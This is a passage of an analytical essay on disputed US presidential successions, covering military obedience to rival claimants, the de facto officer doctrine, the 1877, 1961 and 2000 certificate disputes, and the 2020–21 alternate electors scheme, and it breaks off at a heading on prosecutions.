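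The Supreme Court would probably settle the dispute eventually. In the meantime, according to Lawfare, the executive branch would probably follow the legal opinion of the attorney general or the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions officials generally treat as binding. The attorney general would be the outgoing president's appointee and is also in the line of succession. An opinion might not end the confusion, because a president can dismiss both the attorney general and the secretary of defense, so each claimant could announce replacements. A combatant commander might then receive conflicting orders from two people claiming to be secretary of defense.

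### What a service member has to obey

Military law has detailed rules on unlawful orders but no procedure for choosing between two presidents. Ghiotto explains in *(Un)lawful Orders* that courts presume an order to be lawful and that anyone who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. One court-martial convicted a service member who refused an anthrax vaccination. The sentence was thirty days' confinement, demotion to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge.

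The duty to disobey applies only to an order to commit a crime that is so clearly beyond the commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". Troops who carry out an unlawful order can defend themselves by showing that they acted on orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

These tests mostly concern the content of an order and presuppose that the person receiving it knows who their superior is. An order to send an aircraft carrier to the Pacific is ordinary, whether it comes from A or from the Speaker. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the military's rulebook for criminal trials, requires the person giving an order to have authority to give it, but it has no method for deciding which of two people is president. The presumption of lawfulness does not help either, since it would support both people's orders even if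 they contradicted each other.

Most troops would never face this choice directly, because they take orders from a commander they already know. It would fall mainly to the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders. Doubts could still spread down the ranks. An article in Time about the dispute over the 2020 election warned that personnel unsure who was lawfully president might refuse to obey commands.

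The military oath does not settle who is commander in chief. Officers and enlisted members both swear to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted members also swear to obey the orders of the president, but the oath does not name a person. Dehn writes in *The Good Officer?* that "nothing really clarifies what that oath practically requires" when a president ignores their own constitutional duties. Dehn was writing about one president who abuses power, but the oath is no clearer when two people claim the presidency.

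Ghiotto expects officers to rely heavily on official legal opinions. His example is a president who loses an election, claims to be the true winner and orders the military to kill his opponent. Ghiotto argues that a justification from government lawyers would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness", and that officers without legal training would struggle to recognize it as unlawful. In a contest between A and the Speaker, the Justice Department's opinion could have the same effect, giving commanders a strong reason to follow it whether or not it was correct.

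### Orders from someone who turns out not to be president

Suppose the forces obey the Speaker from 20 January, and on 2 February the Supreme Court rules that A has been president all along. The Speaker will have given orders for thirteen days without the right to do so. Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts can treat an official's acts as valid even after finding that the person was not entitled to the office. The person must have held the office under "colour of right", meaning an apparent legal basis such as an election certificate or a statute. The doctrine protects people who relied on a seemingly lawful official and spares the government from reopening everything that official did.

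In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), for example, the Supreme Court found that Congress had set up the Federal Election Commission with improperly appointed members, but left the commission's past acts in force. If courts took the same approach to the Speaker's thirteen days, promotions, supply contracts and routine deployments would probably stand.

The Supreme Court also limited the doctrine in Ryder v. United States (1995). A Coast Guard member appealing his court-martial conviction objected that two of the appeal judges were unconstitutionally appointed. A higher military court agreed but used the de facto officer doctrine to uphold the conviction. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that he was entitled to a new hearing before a properly appointed panel because he had raised his objection in time. Ryder concerned judges, so it may not carry over to military commanders. But the doctrine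 works best when a defect is discovered after the officer has acted, and in a disputed presidency people would object from the start.

Commanders also could not use the de facto officer doctrine to decide which rival claimant to obey, because the result would depend partly on whom they had already obeyed. Courts have traditionally held that an office meant for one person can have only one de facto holder at a time, and they look at who was actually exercising its powers. If all the forces obeyed the Speaker, their obedience would be part of the evidence that the Speaker held the office. If the Pacific forces obeyed A while the European forces obeyed the Speaker, it is unclear whose orders the doctrine would cover.

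Suppose one of the Speaker's orders, on 25 January, was to launch a missile strike. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to a president's military orders, and a ruling that did so could affect only the legal consequences. It might help protect the crew from punishment, though they might already have a defence because they acted on orders. It could not reverse the strike or a retaliation by the country that was hit. It would also come too late to guide the commander, because the courts would not decide who had been president until eight days later.

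## Disputed certificates in 1877, 1961 and 2000

States have rarely sent Congress conflicting papers about who their electors are. The Hayes–Tilden election of 1876 produced the worst case, and Hawaii produced a harmless one in 1960. In 2000 Florida issued only one certificate, but the candidates fought in court for more than two weeks over the vote count it was based on.

| Dispute | Certificates | What settled it | Time left before the new term | Who commanded the forces |
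| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four states, 1876–77 | Rival papers covering 20 electoral votes | A special commission, then the count that ended on 2 March 1877 | 2 days | Ulysses Grant |
| Hawaii, 1960–61 | One for Richard Nixon's electors (28 November), one for John F. Kennedy's (4 January) | A court-ordered recount, which the joint session accepted on 6 January 1961 | 14 days | Dwight Eisenhower |
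| Florida, 2000 | One, for George W. Bush's electors (26 November) | The Supreme Court's ruling of 12 December 2000 | 39 days | Bill Clinton |

### Four states and twenty votes

Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, had 184 undisputed electoral votes in 1876 and needed 185 of the 369. Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, had 165. The remaining 20 came from Louisiana (8), South Carolina (7), Florida (4) and Oregon (1). In all four states, rival electors voted on 6 December and sent their papers to Washington.

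In the three southern states, boards under Republican control had thrown out ballots, citing fraud and voter intimidation. Tilden led in Louisiana by more than 6,000 votes until the board rejected about 13,000 of his and 2,000 of Hayes's. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 3*, an official collection of House rulings from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, records who signed each certificate.

In Florida, Governor Marcellus Stearns certified Hayes's electors. Stearns then lost his office to a Democrat, George Drew, who, as governor, signed lists naming Tilden's electors on 26 January 1877.

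Two men claimed to be governor of Louisiana. William Kellogg, a Republican, certified Hayes's electors, and John McEnery, a Democrat, certified Tilden's. Each was also an elector on the slate he certified. A rule to follow "the governor's certificate" would not have identified a single document until somebody decided which man was governor. Kellogg's supporters argued that the state's courts and legislature, and every department of the federal government, had recognised him.

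The state had also sent rival papers in 1873, and Congress counted neither set. One carried the seal and signature of a secretary of state who, according to a senator's objection, no longer held either the office or the seal. The governor had signed the other, but a member of the House objected that the man who countersigned it was not the assistant secretary of state he claimed to be.

South Carolina's governor, Daniel Chamberlain, certified Hayes's electors under the state seal. A Republican senator objected that the papers sent by Tilden's electors had neither the seal nor a governor's certificate.

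Oregon's dispute was about eligibility. Hayes had clearly carried the state, but one of his three electors, John Watts, was a postmaster, and the Constitution bars federal office-holders from being electors. The Democratic governor therefore certified the other two Hayes electors and E. A. Cronin, the Tilden candidate with the most votes, although Cronin had received about a thousand fewer than Watts. The two Hayes electors refused to work with Cronin. After Watts resigned as both postmaster and elector, they appointed him to fill the vacancy. Cronin appointed two other electors in their place, and his group reported two votes for Hayes and one for Tilden.

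### The Electoral Commission

Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, and the two could not agree on who had the power to choose between conflicting certificates. They passed a law, which Grant signed on 29 January 1877, that sent each conflict to a commission of five representatives, five senators and five Supreme Court justices. The commission's decisions would stand unless both houses rejected them.

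The commission was meant to have seven Republicans, seven Democrats and one independent, Justice David Davis. But the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the Senate just as the bill was passing, and he withdrew. Justice Joseph Bradley, a Republican, took the last seat. The commission then decided all four states for Hayes by eight votes to seven. The Senate accepted each decision and the House rejected it, so the decisions stood.

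In the Florida case, the majority refused to hear evidence from outside the papers themselves. It also disregarded everything Florida's courts, legislature and new governor had done after the electors voted, including Drew's lists. In the Louisiana case, it declined to ask whether the board had counted honestly. In the Oregon case, the same majority set aside a genuine certificate from an undisputed governor. It reasoned that state law gave the canvass to the secretary of state alone, so the governor's choice of Cronin was "without authority of law" and "therefore void".

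These rulings consistently follow whichever official or board state law put in charge of the canvass. But it's hard to believe the commissioners based their decisions on that principle, since it favoured Hayes every time and none of them broke with his party. Other rules that sound equally neutral would have given a different result. The table treats Kellogg as Louisiana's governor throughout.

| Rule for choosing among the papers | Hayes | Tilden | Result |
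| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the official or board in charge of the canvass | 185 | 184 | Hayes wins |
| Follow the governor in office when the electors voted | 184 | 185 | Tilden wins |
| The same, but let Florida's later governor replace the earlier certificate | 180 | 189 | Tilden wins |
| Count none of the 20 votes | 165 | 184 | Nobody has a majority of 369 |

If Congress had also subtracted the 20 votes from the total in the last case, Tilden would have needed only 175 and would have won. The 2022 Act is closest to the second rule because it relies on governors. Setting its deadlines aside, the Act would probably have made Tilden president by one vote unless a court had ordered a governor to change a certificate in time. It also does not specify how to determine which of two claimants is the governor.

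### The last days of the 1877 count

The House could still have stopped the count. On 28 February a Democratic member, Abram Hewitt, produced a package that he said purported to contain Vermont's electoral votes. The presiding officer refused it because he could open only papers he had received by the first Thursday of February. According to *Hinds' Precedents*, the House debated the package the next day amid "great confusion". It voted 148 to 116 against a resolution not to meet the Senate again until the presiding officer opened the package. If 17 members had switched sides, the count would have stopped three days before Grant's term ended.

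The Speaker, Samuel Randall, was a Democrat and thought the presiding officer was wrong to refuse the package. He still blocked several delaying motions and, after the House voted on Vermont, told the Senate that the House was ready to continue. When a Texas member then proposed that the House choose a president at once, Randall refused to take up the proposal separately.

A Kentucky member had also asked, during the joint session, whether enough senators were present for a quorum. The presiding officer ignored him and went on. This is only a weak precedent for continuing a count after a walkout, because nobody ruled on whether a quorum was necessary.

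The count ended on 2 March with Hayes winning 185 to 184. Sunstein attributes the outcome to the "Bargain of 1877", a supposed deal in which southern Democrats accepted Hayes in return for an end to Reconstruction, the federal effort to remake the South after the Civil War. Historians dispute whether the deal put Hayes in office. Sunstein adds that Hayes had lost the popular vote and "probably the electoral vote as well".

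### Grant's army

Grant commanded the army throughout the dispute and was leaving office whichever candidate won. He reportedly said in private that he thought Tilden had won. The regular army was small and scattered, while many Democratic governors had state militias, so neither party could count on winning by force.

Still, the army was part of the dispute, because Grant had stationed soldiers in South Carolina during the election. Democrats objected that these troops had prevented a free vote and were propping up a "pretended" state government, whose governor had certified Hayes's electors. The commission answered that the president had sent the troops at the state's request to suppress an insurrection, and that he and Congress had recognised the state's government.

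If the Democrats were right, the incumbent president's troops helped keep a governor in office, and that governor's signature then helped choose the next commander. This is a problem for any force that takes its orders from the certified winner, because the incumbent may be able to use that force to influence who gets certified, and checking the signatures more carefully would not prevent it.

### Hawaii's late certificate

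Early figures from Hawaii's first presidential election put Kennedy 92 votes ahead. The official tabulation put Nixon ahead by 141, but its sheets contained obvious errors. In 34 precincts, for example, the votes for the two men added up to more than the total cast. James Kealoha, the Republican acting governor, certified Nixon's electors anyway on 28 November 1960. He may have had no choice, because he had no power to inspect the ballots.

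Democrats had asked a state court for a recount six days earlier. Take Care's *How to decide a very close election for presidential electors part 2* (2020) follows what happened next:

- On 13 December the safe-harbor deadline under the 1887 Act passed, with Kealoha's certificate the only one in existence.
- On 14 December Judge Ronald Jamieson ordered a partial recount. Roll Call's *What happens when a state can’t decide on its electors* (2020) adds that he rejected Republican attempts to stop it.
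- By 18 December Kennedy was 55 votes ahead in the partial recount.
- On 19 December both slates of electors met at the state capitol and voted, and the judge extended the recount to the whole state.
- On 28 December he ruled that Kennedy had won, and two days later he entered the judgment. The final margin was 115 votes.
- On 4 January 1961 Governor William Quinn, also a Republican, signed a new certificate for Kennedy's electors. It reached Congress on the morning of the count.

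As vice president, Nixon presided over the joint session that counted the electoral votes from the election he had lost to Kennedy. He announced that he had three certificates from Hawaii: one from the Republican electors, one from the Democratic electors, and one from the Archivist confirming that the Democratic papers were authentic. He suggested counting Kennedy's electors "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and nobody objected. Hawaii could not change the result, because Kennedy had 300 electoral votes without it and needed 269.

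In 1877 the commission rejected Drew's certificate from Florida because he signed it after the electors had voted. The joint session of 1961 accepted Quinn's certificate, although he had also signed late. A completed recount supported Quinn's certificate, and his own party's candidate presided over the session. A machine that checked signatures would have accepted both Kealoha's certificate and Quinn's, and would have needed a further rule about dates or court judgments to choose between them.

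### Hawaii under the 2022 Act

The Congressional Research Service explains that under the 2022 Act, a governor's timely certificate stands unless a court grants relief before the day the electors meet. Kealoha signed more than two weeks before the deadline. When the electors met on 19 December, Jamieson had ordered a recount but had not yet ordered a new certificate. His judgment came eleven days after that meeting, which would have been too late under the Act, even though the current calendar would have moved the meeting to 20 December.

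So Nixon's electors would probably have stood, although Kennedy won the state. A federal court can still rule on a federal question after the electors vote, but this dispute concerned errors in adding up votes under state law. Democrats held both houses in January 1961 and could have tried to strike Nixon's three votes as "not lawfully certified". That objection would have been weak, because Kealoha had certified the official tabulation, and even if it had succeeded, Congress could not have counted Kennedy's electors instead.

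A faster court could have prevented this. Jamieson issued his first recount order on 14 December, more than three weeks after the petition, and ruled fourteen days later. If he had issued the order in the first days of December, the recount might have finished before the electors met. By the time they met, he could have protected Kennedy only by ordering a new certificate based on an unfinished recount.

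States may not always be able to settle a close result quickly. Take Care gives two examples from statewide contests: officials certified the winner of Washington's 2004 election for governor on 30 December, and Minnesota's recount for its 2008 Senate race ended on 6 January. The article recommended Hawaii's approach, in which both slates vote and the governor later tells Congress which one won. It also mentions a bill by Senator Marco Rubio that would have moved the safe-harbor date to 1 January and the electors' vote to 2 January. Congress instead kept the vote in mid-December and, with the 2022 Act, made the certificates harder to correct afterwards. In a contest as close as Hawaii's, making the result final earlier could mean certifying the wrong winner.

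### Florida's 537 votes

In 2000 the presidency depended on Florida's 25 electoral votes. On 26 November state officials certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes out of nearly six million, and Governor Jeb Bush, the candidate's brother, signed the certificate of ascertainment. Al Gore challenged the result in state court. On 8 December the Florida Supreme Court ordered a manual recount of ballots on which the machines had registered no vote for president.

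The U.S. Supreme Court suspended the recount the next day and ended it on 12 December, in *Bush v. Gore*. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*, the Court found that ordering recounts without setting standards for them violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Five of the nine justices held there was no time for a new recount, because 12 December was the safe-harbor deadline and Florida had meant to meet it. Gore conceded the following day.

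The certificate never changed in this case. It was valid on its face from 26 November, but for the next sixteen days a court order could have led to its replacement. A system that recorded Bush as Florida's winner on 26 November would have been right in the end, but wrong if the recount had continued and Gore had overtaken him.

In 2000, Representative Patsy Mink, a Hawaii Democrat, suggested that her state's recount after the 1960 election could be a "roadmap" for letting Florida's continue past the deadline. Point of Order's *What the 1960 Hawaii Presidential Election Meant for Bush v. Gore* (2016) is sceptical because one governor's decision under Hawaiian law could not show what Florida's governor should or would do. Hawaii's governor, Quinn, had signed for the other party's electors after a court ruled for them. Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, would have had to do the same against his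 brother, with the presidency at stake. Gore's electors also never cast rival votes, so under the 1887 Act a later certificate would have had no votes to go with it.

Had the 2022 Act applied in 2000, a state court could have ordered a new certificate up to the day before the electors met on 18 December. The five justices' argument about the deadline would therefore have been weaker, although five more days might not have been enough for a recount with proper standards.

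Gore presided over the joint session on 6 January 2001. According to the Congressional Record (2001), he told members that the tellers would count the votes once they had established that the certificates were "authentic and correct in form". Some House Democrats tried to object to Florida's votes, but no senator would sign their objections. Florida's certificate was undoubtedly authentic, and the session did not examine who had won the state.

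### Lessons and limits

These disputes are good evidence that genuine certificates can conflict or be wrong. The disputes in Florida, Oregon and Hawaii arose without anyone forging a governor's signature. Better seals and digital signatures would not have settled whether the signer had authority, whether a later certificate replaced an earlier one, or whether the vote count was correct.

The disputes of 1877, 1961 and 2000 are poor evidence of how often certificates are disputed or how a future dispute would end. Three cases in more than a century are too few to estimate a rate, and the choice between rival certificates decided the presidency only in 1877. Congress settled that dispute through a commission created by a law that applied to no other election.

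These disputes show even less about the armed forces. No one gave the army rival orders in any of them, because a winner emerged before the term ended and the incumbent's authority until then was never in question. Grant, Eisenhower and Clinton were all leaving after two terms, so none of them could keep command by prolonging the dispute. Nixon and Gore were sitting vice presidents, and both announced their own defeats. In 2020, by contrast, the candidate who disputed the result was the incumbent president.

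## The alternate electors of 2020–21

Joe Biden won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Donald Trump, who remained commander in chief until noon on 20 January 2021, tried to overturn the result. On 14 December 2020, the day the electors met, 84 of his supporters in seven states that Biden had won signed papers giving those states' electoral votes to Trump. All seven states had already certified Biden's electors. Trump's side called the signers "alternate" or "contingent" electors, and prosecutors called them fraudulent.

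Most of the evidence comes from two official investigations. The House committee on the 6 January attack published its account in *Fake Electors and the "The President of the Senate Strategy"*, a chapter of its 2022 report. Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump, published his in the *Final Report of the Special Counsel Under 28 C.F.R. § 600.8* (Smith 2025). No defence lawyer cross-examined either investigation's witnesses at a trial of Trump, but both accounts rest largely on the planners' own memos, emails and text messages.

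### From a backup plan to a plan for Congress

The plan began as a way to gain time in Wisconsin. On 18 November Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer who had volunteered to help Trump's campaign, sent a memo to James Troupis, its lawyer in that state. Chesebro (2020) proposed that Trump's electors vote on 14 December even if Trump was behind and nobody had certified them. The Constitution requires electors in every state to vote on the same day, so if a court later found that Trump had won Wisconsin, his electors would need to have voted that day.

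*Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (Chesebro 2020), a memo of 6 December, extended the idea to all six states that the campaign was then contesting. New Mexico later became the seventh. Chesebro also set out an argument that the vice president alone could open and count the votes, and that anything in the 1887 Act to the contrary was unconstitutional. He wrote that he was "not necessarily advising this course of action", but that the electors had to vote on 14 December to keep it possible. The memo included a section on presenting the votes as a routine measure.

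Federal prosecutors called this memo a "sharp departure" from the Wisconsin plan, according to CBS News, but the change may have been less sudden. Just Security's *Timeline False Alternate Slate of Electors Scheme* quotes a message that Chesebro sent Troupis before finishing the first memo. He already had ideas about how state legislators could help Trump's supporters in the joint session "cast doubt on the validity" of Biden's votes.

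On 9 December, in *Statutory Requirements for December 14 Electoral Votes* (Chesebro 2020), Chesebro conceded that none of Trump's electors in the six states had a certificate, and he reviewed the state rules they would have to follow. He thought the plan "very problematic" in Nevada, where the law required the secretary of state to preside over the electors' meeting. The secretary was a Republican but had already signed for Biden's electors.

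Four days later Chesebro emailed Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, about what he called the "President of the Senate" strategy. Under this theory, the vice president could refuse to count Biden's votes from a state simply because two sets of votes existed, so a court or legislature no longer needed to approve the alternate votes.

Trump promoted the plan himself. In early December he and John Eastman, a law professor advising him, called the chair of the Republican National Committee to ask for help gathering the electors. Eastman told her the votes were a precaution in case a lawsuit changed a state's result. On 11 December the Supreme Court threw out a suit by Texas against four of the states, and the campaign's senior lawyers withdrew from the project, leaving Giuliani's team to continue it. Matthew Morgan, the campaign's general counsel, told the House committee that electors without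 a certificate of ascertainment were "not valid".

### Pressure on state officials and legislatures

The alternate electors would have had a much stronger claim if a state had refused to certify Biden's win or had withdrawn its certificate. Trump and his allies tried to make this happen in several states.

In Michigan, the attempt to block certification came closest to succeeding at the county level. On 17 November, the two Republicans on the four-member canvassing board of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying the results, then reversed themselves a few hours later. Trump called them that night, and the next day they tried to withdraw their votes to certify, but state officials said it was too late. The state board certified the results 3–0 on 23 November, with one Republican abstaining. The other Republican, Aaron Van Langevelde, said the law gave the board no choice.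 If he had also abstained, the board could not have certified that day, and a court would probably have had to order it to act.

Trump called Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, on 9 November. According to Smith, Ducey asked for evidence of fraud, and Trump suggested he would send it but never did. Ducey certified Biden's win on 30 November. On 2 January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin. He also suggested that Raffensperger risked criminal liability by not reporting fraud. Raffensperger refused. Georgia had by then counted its ballots three times and certified the result twice. Smith found that Trump made such claims only to state executives and legislators of his own party, and only in states he had lost.

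Trump also wanted Republican legislatures to appoint his electors directly. On 20 November he met Michigan's legislative leaders at the White House. The state's Senate majority leader told him he had lost because he did badly with educated women. Two days later, Trump and Giuliani called Rusty Bowers, the Speaker of the Arizona House, who asked for proof. About a week after the call, Giuliani told Bowers, "We don't have the evidence, but we have lots of theories."

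These legislators would also have needed a legal basis for replacing the electors. In Wisconsin, a legislative attorney had advised the Assembly Speaker that the legislature could not reverse the voters' choice after an election. In an email headed *possible strategy on whether Legislature can select the Trump electors* (Chesebro 2020), Chesebro replied that this advice overlooked an 1845 statute on failed elections, which Congress has since repealed. No legislature acted on the idea.

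Late in December a Justice Department official, Jeffrey Clark, drafted a letter urging the contested states to call their legislatures into session. It said the department had "identified significant concerns" about the results. His superiors refused to send it because they knew of no such concerns. Trump considered making Clark acting attorney general so that the letter would go out. He dropped the idea on 3 January, after officials warned him of mass resignations.

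Some of the people who stopped these efforts had campaigned for Trump or worked for him. Clear legal duties and public vote counts made it easier for them to refuse. But at several points, the decision might have been different if one or two of them had been replaced.

### The papers signed on 14 December

Fourteen of Trump's original nominees did not take part, and the organisers found substitutes. One nominee in Pennsylvania told Smith's investigators that the plan was "illegal". Many who signed believed the campaign would use their votes only if Trump won in court. Several of them told Smith's team that they would have refused if they had known about the plan for 6 January.

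A few people understood more. A lawyer advising Arizona's Republicans talked to Chesebro and then wrote in an email that the electors would be sending "fake" votes to the vice president. He soon wrote again to say that "alternative" was probably a better word.

The signers in five states described themselves as "the duly elected and qualified Electors". New Mexico's group signed "on the understanding that it might later be determined" that they were the electors, and Pennsylvania's signed in case a final court order or another lawful proceeding recognised them. The Pennsylvania electors had been nervous, and according to an email from their state party's lawyer, organisers had promised them conditional wording, a legal opinion from a national firm, and protection against legal costs. They got the wording, but the campaign never agreed to cover their legal costs.

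| State | Electoral votes | Governor's party | Signers' claim to be electors | Problems that the Senate parliamentarian noted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 11 | Republican | Unconditional | No state seal; no sign that the governor had supplied papers |
| Georgia | 16 | Republican | Unconditional | As in Arizona, plus substitutes without the governor's approval |
| Michigan | 16 | Democratic | Unconditional | Arrived too late |
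| Nevada | 6 | Democratic | Unconditional | As in Arizona |
| New Mexico | 5 | Democratic | Conditional | As in Georgia |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | Democratic | Conditional | As in Georgia |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Democratic | Unconditional | Arrived too late |

Michigan's paper also falsely stated that the electors had met in the state capitol in Lansing at 2 p.m. They had signed it earlier that day at the Republican Party's headquarters, and they could not get into the capitol. A reader in Washington could not have discovered this from the document.

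Chesebro had told the groups to send their votes by registered mail. The Michigan and Wisconsin votes had still not reached Congress in early January, so the campaign had them flown to Washington. On the morning of 6 January, an aide to Representative Mike Kelly messaged Chris Hodgson, who worked for Vice President Mike Pence, to offer him both packets. Hodgson ignored the message. Senator Ron Johnson's chief of staff then told Hodgson that the senator needed to hand Pence an alternate slate. Hodgson replied, "Do not give that to him."

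Johnson has said that his involvement lasted only seconds. Messages released in a lawsuit settlement indicate that he and his top aide knew the papers were about alternate electors, according to CBS 58's *New documents show Ron Johnson's office was told Jan. 6 documents were about alternate electors*.

### Why Pence did not present them

The alternate electors could write their own certificates of vote, but no governor had given them the certificates of ascertainment that had to accompany the certificates of vote. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's adviser on procedure, checked the papers by 3 January and recorded the defects in the table.

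Pence relied on this check when he presided over the count. Vice presidents had traditionally introduced each state's certificate with a short statement that it was regular and authentic. Pence used a longer statement, saying for each state that the parliamentarians had advised him this was the only paper that was presented as a return from the state and had a certificate from a state authority attached. By that test, each state had sent only one return, so he did not have to decide who had won Arizona or Georgia.

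This was a sensible reading of the 1887 Act, though the Act did not state it explicitly. The Act's reference to papers "purporting to be" certificates plainly covered the alternate ones, but the parliamentarians read it together with the requirement that electors attach the governor's certificate. Had they read it alone, anyone could have created a rival return. A separate group of private citizens in Arizona did send in papers for Trump, bearing a copy of the state seal.

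A computer could have made the same check, and it would have rejected all seven alternate slates because no governor had signed them. But it could not have detected a governor who signed for the loser.

### If a governor had signed

If Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, had given in to Trump and signed a second certificate on 14 December naming Trump's sixteen electors, their papers would have passed the parliamentarians' test. Pence would then have had to present two returns from Georgia.

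Under the 1887 Act, Congress should still have counted Biden's electors, because Georgia had finished its recount and recertified the result on 7 December, one day before the safe-harbor deadline. Trump's supporters could have answered that Congress accepted a governor's later certificate from Hawaii in 1961, though that certificate followed a court-ordered recount. The two houses would then have voted, probably for Biden's electors, since Democrats controlled the House and few Republican senators supported the objections that members did raise. If the houses had disagreed, the Act's tie-breaker would not have helped, because Kemp would have certified both sets of electors.

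Even so, Georgia alone could not have re-elected Trump. Of the states with alternate electors, only Arizona and Georgia had Republican governors, and together they had 27 electoral votes. If both had certified Trump's electors and Congress had counted them, Biden would still have won by 279 to 259. Trump would have needed at least one more state, where a Democratic governor would have had to certify his electors or be bypassed.

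The parliamentarians' check was therefore easy in 2020, and Biden's margin was a second protection. An election that turned on one state, as in 2000, would have had neither protection if that state's governor had cooperated with the alternate electors. Under the 2022 Act, such a governor could do more damage by certifying the loser's electors first, because only a court can replace a certificate issued on time.

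### The vice president's supposed power to decide

With no governor or legislature willing to help, the plan depended on Pence. Eastman set it out in a two-page memo on 23 December. He began by stating that seven states had sent "dual slates of electors", and proposed that Pence set aside all their votes and declare that the states had appointed no valid electors.

| Treatment of the seven states' 84 votes | Biden | Trump | Needed to win | Result |
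| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the certified electors | 306 | 232 | 270 | Biden wins |
| Count the alternate electors | 222 | 316 | 270 | Trump wins |
| Count neither, and subtract 84 from the total | 222 | 232 | 228 | Trump wins |
| Count neither, and keep the total at 538 | 222 | 232 | 270 | Nobody wins, and the House chooses |

Eastman wanted Pence to announce Trump's victory on the basis of the third row. If Democrats protested that a candidate needed 270 votes, Pence could fall back on the fourth row, because Republicans controlled most of the state delegations in the House. Both routes needed the alternate electors' papers only so that Pence could say the seven states were in dispute. Congress did not have to accept any of the alternate votes.

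In a longer memo on 3 January, Eastman added the option of sending the dispute back to the state legislatures. Trump brought him to the Oval Office the next day to persuade Pence. According to Smith, Eastman admitted under questioning that either rejecting the votes or returning them to the states would violate the 1887 Act. When Pence pointed out that even Trump's own lawyer did not think the vice president could return the votes, Trump said he "like[d] the other thing better", which Pence took to mean rejecting the votes outright. Smith also cites an October 2020 email in which Eastman conceded that neither the Constitution nor federal law supported the strategy.

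Pence repeatedly refused. On 5 January Trump nevertheless said in a statement that he and Pence were "in total agreement" that the vice president had the power to act. Shortly before the count began, Pence published a letter saying he did not have that power.

It isn't clear what would have happened if Pence had agreed. Majorities in both houses opposed the plan and would probably have tried to overrule him, but the 1887 Act had no procedure for a presiding officer who ignored its rules. If the dispute had lasted until 20 January, Trump could have claimed a second term based on Pence's announcement while Congress recognised someone else. The armed forces would then have faced rival presidents, one of whom had commanded them until that day.

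### Objections and the attack on the Capitol

Some Republican members of Congress used the ordinary procedure to object to Biden's votes. The count began at about 1 p.m. on 6 January and soon stopped for debate on Arizona's votes. Trump had just told a crowd near the White House that Pence might still change the result, although Pence had told him that morning that he would not. Thousands of people marched to the Capitol.

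Rioters broke into the Capitol at about 2:13 p.m. and the Senate stopped work. Trump was watching on television. At 2:24 p.m. he tweeted that Pence "didn't have the courage" to do what was necessary, and a minute later the Secret Service moved Pence to a safer place. Some of the crowd chanted for Pence to be hanged. Smith reports that when an adviser told Trump about the evacuation, he answered, "So what?" Trump did not ask his supporters to leave until 4:17 p.m.

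Senate staff carried out the boxes of state certificates as they fled. Losing the certificates would have delayed the count, but the result would have survived because duplicates existed elsewhere.

The police regained control of the building with reinforcements, including the National Guard, and the count resumed that evening. Giuliani was still leaving messages for senators, asking them to object to as many states as possible and drag the session into the next day so that state legislatures had time to act. Several senators who had planned to object changed their minds after the attack. The objection to Arizona's votes failed by 93 to 6 in the Senate and 303 to 121 in the House. The objection to Pennsylvania's failed by 92 to 7 in the Senate and 282 to 138 in the House. Objections to four other states failed because no senator would sign them. Pence announced Biden's victory at about 3:40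 a.m.

Delay alone could not have kept Trump in command past 20 January. If the count had still been unfinished then, the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, would have been first in line to act as president. Delay would have helped him only if someone had used the time to produce a different result.

### The participants' case

The alternate electors' best argument is that voting on 14 December preserved a right they might otherwise have lost. Chesebro built his first memo around Hawaii, where Kennedy's electors voted without being certified in 1960 and Congress later counted their votes. The Hawaii electors had also signed unconditionally as duly appointed electors, so the wording used in Arizona and Georgia was not new.

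The comparison fits some states better than others. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected Trump's main challenge by only four votes to three on the morning of 14 December, and he could still ask the US Supreme Court to intervene, so casting backup votes there was defensible. But no state had a recount in progress that day, as Hawaii had when its electors voted in 1960. Chesebro acknowledged this difference in an email copied to Giuliani. The House committee adds that most of the litigation was over by then and that no court had cast doubt on the result in any of the seven states.

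The case is much weaker for what happened afterwards. A true contingency plan would have ended once Trump had lost in court, and the campaign's own lawyers treated it as over. But Giuliani, Eastman and Chesebro treated the alternate electors' votes as proof of a dispute, even though those votes had created it.

Eastman and Chesebro also relied on doubts about whether the 1887 Act was constitutional, which some serious scholars shared. Eastman pointed out that John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, as vice presidents, had each presided over the count that made him president and had counted votes from states whose papers were questionable. But neither man had to choose between rival slates, and neither threw out a state's votes. Even if the Act was unconstitutional, the vice president would not necessarily have the power to decide alone, because Congress could have claimed that power equally well.

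David Carter, a federal judge in California, considered the plan in March 2022, when Eastman tried to keep his emails from the House committee. Carter wrote that "the illegality of the plan was obvious" and found it more likely than not that Trump had corruptly tried to obstruct the joint session. The ruling was about access to documents, and a criminal conviction would have required much stronger proof.

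Judges have been more doubtful about the cases against people who merely signed. In August 2026 a Nevada judge, Mary Kay Holthus, dismissed the case against the state's six alternate electors. Their lawyers had called the signing "political theater". NPR's *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026) reports that Holthus found too little evidence that the electors meant to deceive officials, partly because they had announced what they were doing and broadcast the ceremony online. She also found that prosecutors had withheld evidence favourable to the defence from the grand jury.

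That reasoning would be harder to apply in Georgia, where a campaign worker asked the electors for "complete secrecy" and told them to say they were meeting a state senator.

### Prosecutions and pardons

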